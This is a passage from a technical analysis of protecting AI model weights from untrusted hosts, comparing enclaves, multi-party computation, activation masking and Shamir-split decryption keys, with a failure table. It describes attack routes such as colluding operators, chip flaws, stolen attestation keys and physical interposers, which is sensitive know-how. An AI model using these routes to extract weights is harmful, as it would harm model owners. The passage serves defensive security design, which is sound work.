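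They didn't attack Slalom or Talaria. But Talaria also builds its masks from a fixed set that the cloud knows. If the set has fewer masks than an activation list has numbers, the cloud should be able to filter out the masks and see part of the activations. Huang, Zhao and colleagues state that their masks aren't confined to a smaller space in this way, which is hard to reconcile with how they construct them. Nobody appears to have tested the attack on Talaria.

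If masks are reused, a dishonest host can steal the weights without any hardware failure. Even with new masks, the weights are only as safe as the enclave, and the scrambling may still fail if the owner fine-tuned a public model. A confidential GPU is usually a better choice on a server, since it loses little speed. Masking makes more sense for phones and other devices without such a GPU.

### Sharing only the decryption key

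The last combination splits the key to the weights into shares and leaves the model whole. It could be used to implement the shared control that OpenMined proposed, in which any two of three members can approve a model's use.

The owner encrypts the weights, splits the key using Shamir's scheme, and gives each member one share. Alder hosts the encrypted model. Alder's enclave sends the members an attestation and a public key, and those who agree to the run send back their shares, encrypted with that public key. Once the enclave has two shares, it rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model normally.

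The key is only a few dozen bytes long, so combining the shares takes almost no time. The model then runs at the normal speed of a TEE, far faster than under MPC. Nobody appears to have published measurements of this arrangement for model weights, but companies use it for smaller secrets. Station70, which recovers backup keys, says it combines the three shares of a key only inside a Nitro enclave, after enough of the customer's approvers have agreed. Privy splits the keys to customers' cryptocurrency wallets and says a complete key exists only inside an enclave.

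Station70's enclave shuts down as soon as it finishes a recovery. An enclave that serves a model may hold readable weights for months, which gives Alder much more time to attack it. If the attack succeeds, Alder gets the whole model, no matter how many members had to approve starting the enclave.

Splitting the key also does little against forged attestations, because one forgery can deceive all the members if they check the same chip maker's signature. It would help if one member checked something else, such as whether the machine is on an approved list and in a guarded building. Any two members can also collude to rebuild the key and decrypt a stolen copy of the file without an enclave, so it is safer if the host isn't a member.

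The members control only whether the model starts. To give them continuing control, the owner could write the program so that it deletes the weights after a set number of tokens unless two members approve again. This works only if Alder hasn't already copied the weights.

### When one failure is enough

Even with a single TEE, exposing data can require two failures. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a paper on processing private data in enclaves, argues that the data stays private as long as either the chip maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. A flaw in the chip does harm only if someone with access to the machine exploits it. But a model owner who doesn't trust the host has to assume that the host would exploit it, so only the chip protects the weights.

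When two servers each keep their share of the weights in an enclave, an attacker needs both a dishonest operator and a broken enclave at each server. If the enclaves are the same make, one flaw may be enough to break both. In STAMP, by contrast, an attacker can succeed by either getting two operators to collude or breaking a chip.

Suppose the operators have a 10 percent chance of colluding and the trusted hardware, independently, has a 10 percent chance of failing. The risk is 1 percent if an attacker needs both failures, but 19 percent if either is enough, which is almost twice the risk of depending on just one of them. STAMP's chips make MPC faster but probably less secure, because either failure is enough.

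In every column, the attacker already controls the software on one host and then gains the advantage named at the top. A chip flaw here means one that lets the host's software open an enclave or trusted chip. The table covers only servers that send correct numbers and enclaves whose programs have no bugs.

| Design | Colluding operator | Remotely exploitable chip flaw | Physical attack at one site | Dishonest chip maker |
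|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC alone, two servers | Exposed | Safe | Safe | Exposed if it supplied both servers |
| One TEE alone | Safe | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Shares in two enclaves of the same make | Safe | Exposed if the attacker controls both hosts | Exposed if a stolen attestation key fools the key service | Exposed |
| Shares in two enclaves of different makes | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
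| Otak | Exposed | Safe if it affects only one make | Exposed if the attacker breaks two makes | Exposed if it supplied both servers' main processors |
| STAMP | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Masked GPU work with new masks | Safe | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Shared decryption key | Safe unless enough key holders join in | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Placing the shares in enclaves of different makes is the only arrangement that withstands every failure in the table, but it may not withstand two at once. If Alder and Birch both keep the servers in their own buildings, they can collude by each physically attacking its own machine. Any company that can host a model can afford the equipment used in TEE.fail. The enclaves still make collusion harder to hide, since each operator needs someone to tamper with the hardware, whereas under plain MPC an administrator only has to copy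 a disk.

Software flaws are easier than physical flaws to exploit on many servers. An attacker who has a program that opens SEV-SNP enclaves can use it on every SEV-SNP host they control, within minutes and from another country. A bug in the MPC program can be worse. If it lets a malformed request read memory, the attacker can send that request to every server without controlling any host, even if the servers use different makes of chip. To install an interposer, someone has to enter each building, and Alder and Birch have separate guards.

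An attacker doesn't always have to repeat a physical attack, though. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use WireTap and Battering RAM against SGX attestation keys. With one stolen key, an attacker might obtain both shares from a key service that accepts any genuine Intel chip. The owner can prevent this by requiring a different make of enclave for each share and accepting only particular machines.

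The attacker doesn't have to enter both buildings at the same time, since a device like DDRop's keeps working after one short visit. Replacing the shares doesn't help while the device is in place. Someone who handles both servers before delivery could install the devices without entering either building, so the owner should have separate suppliers deliver the servers and inspect them before releasing any keys.
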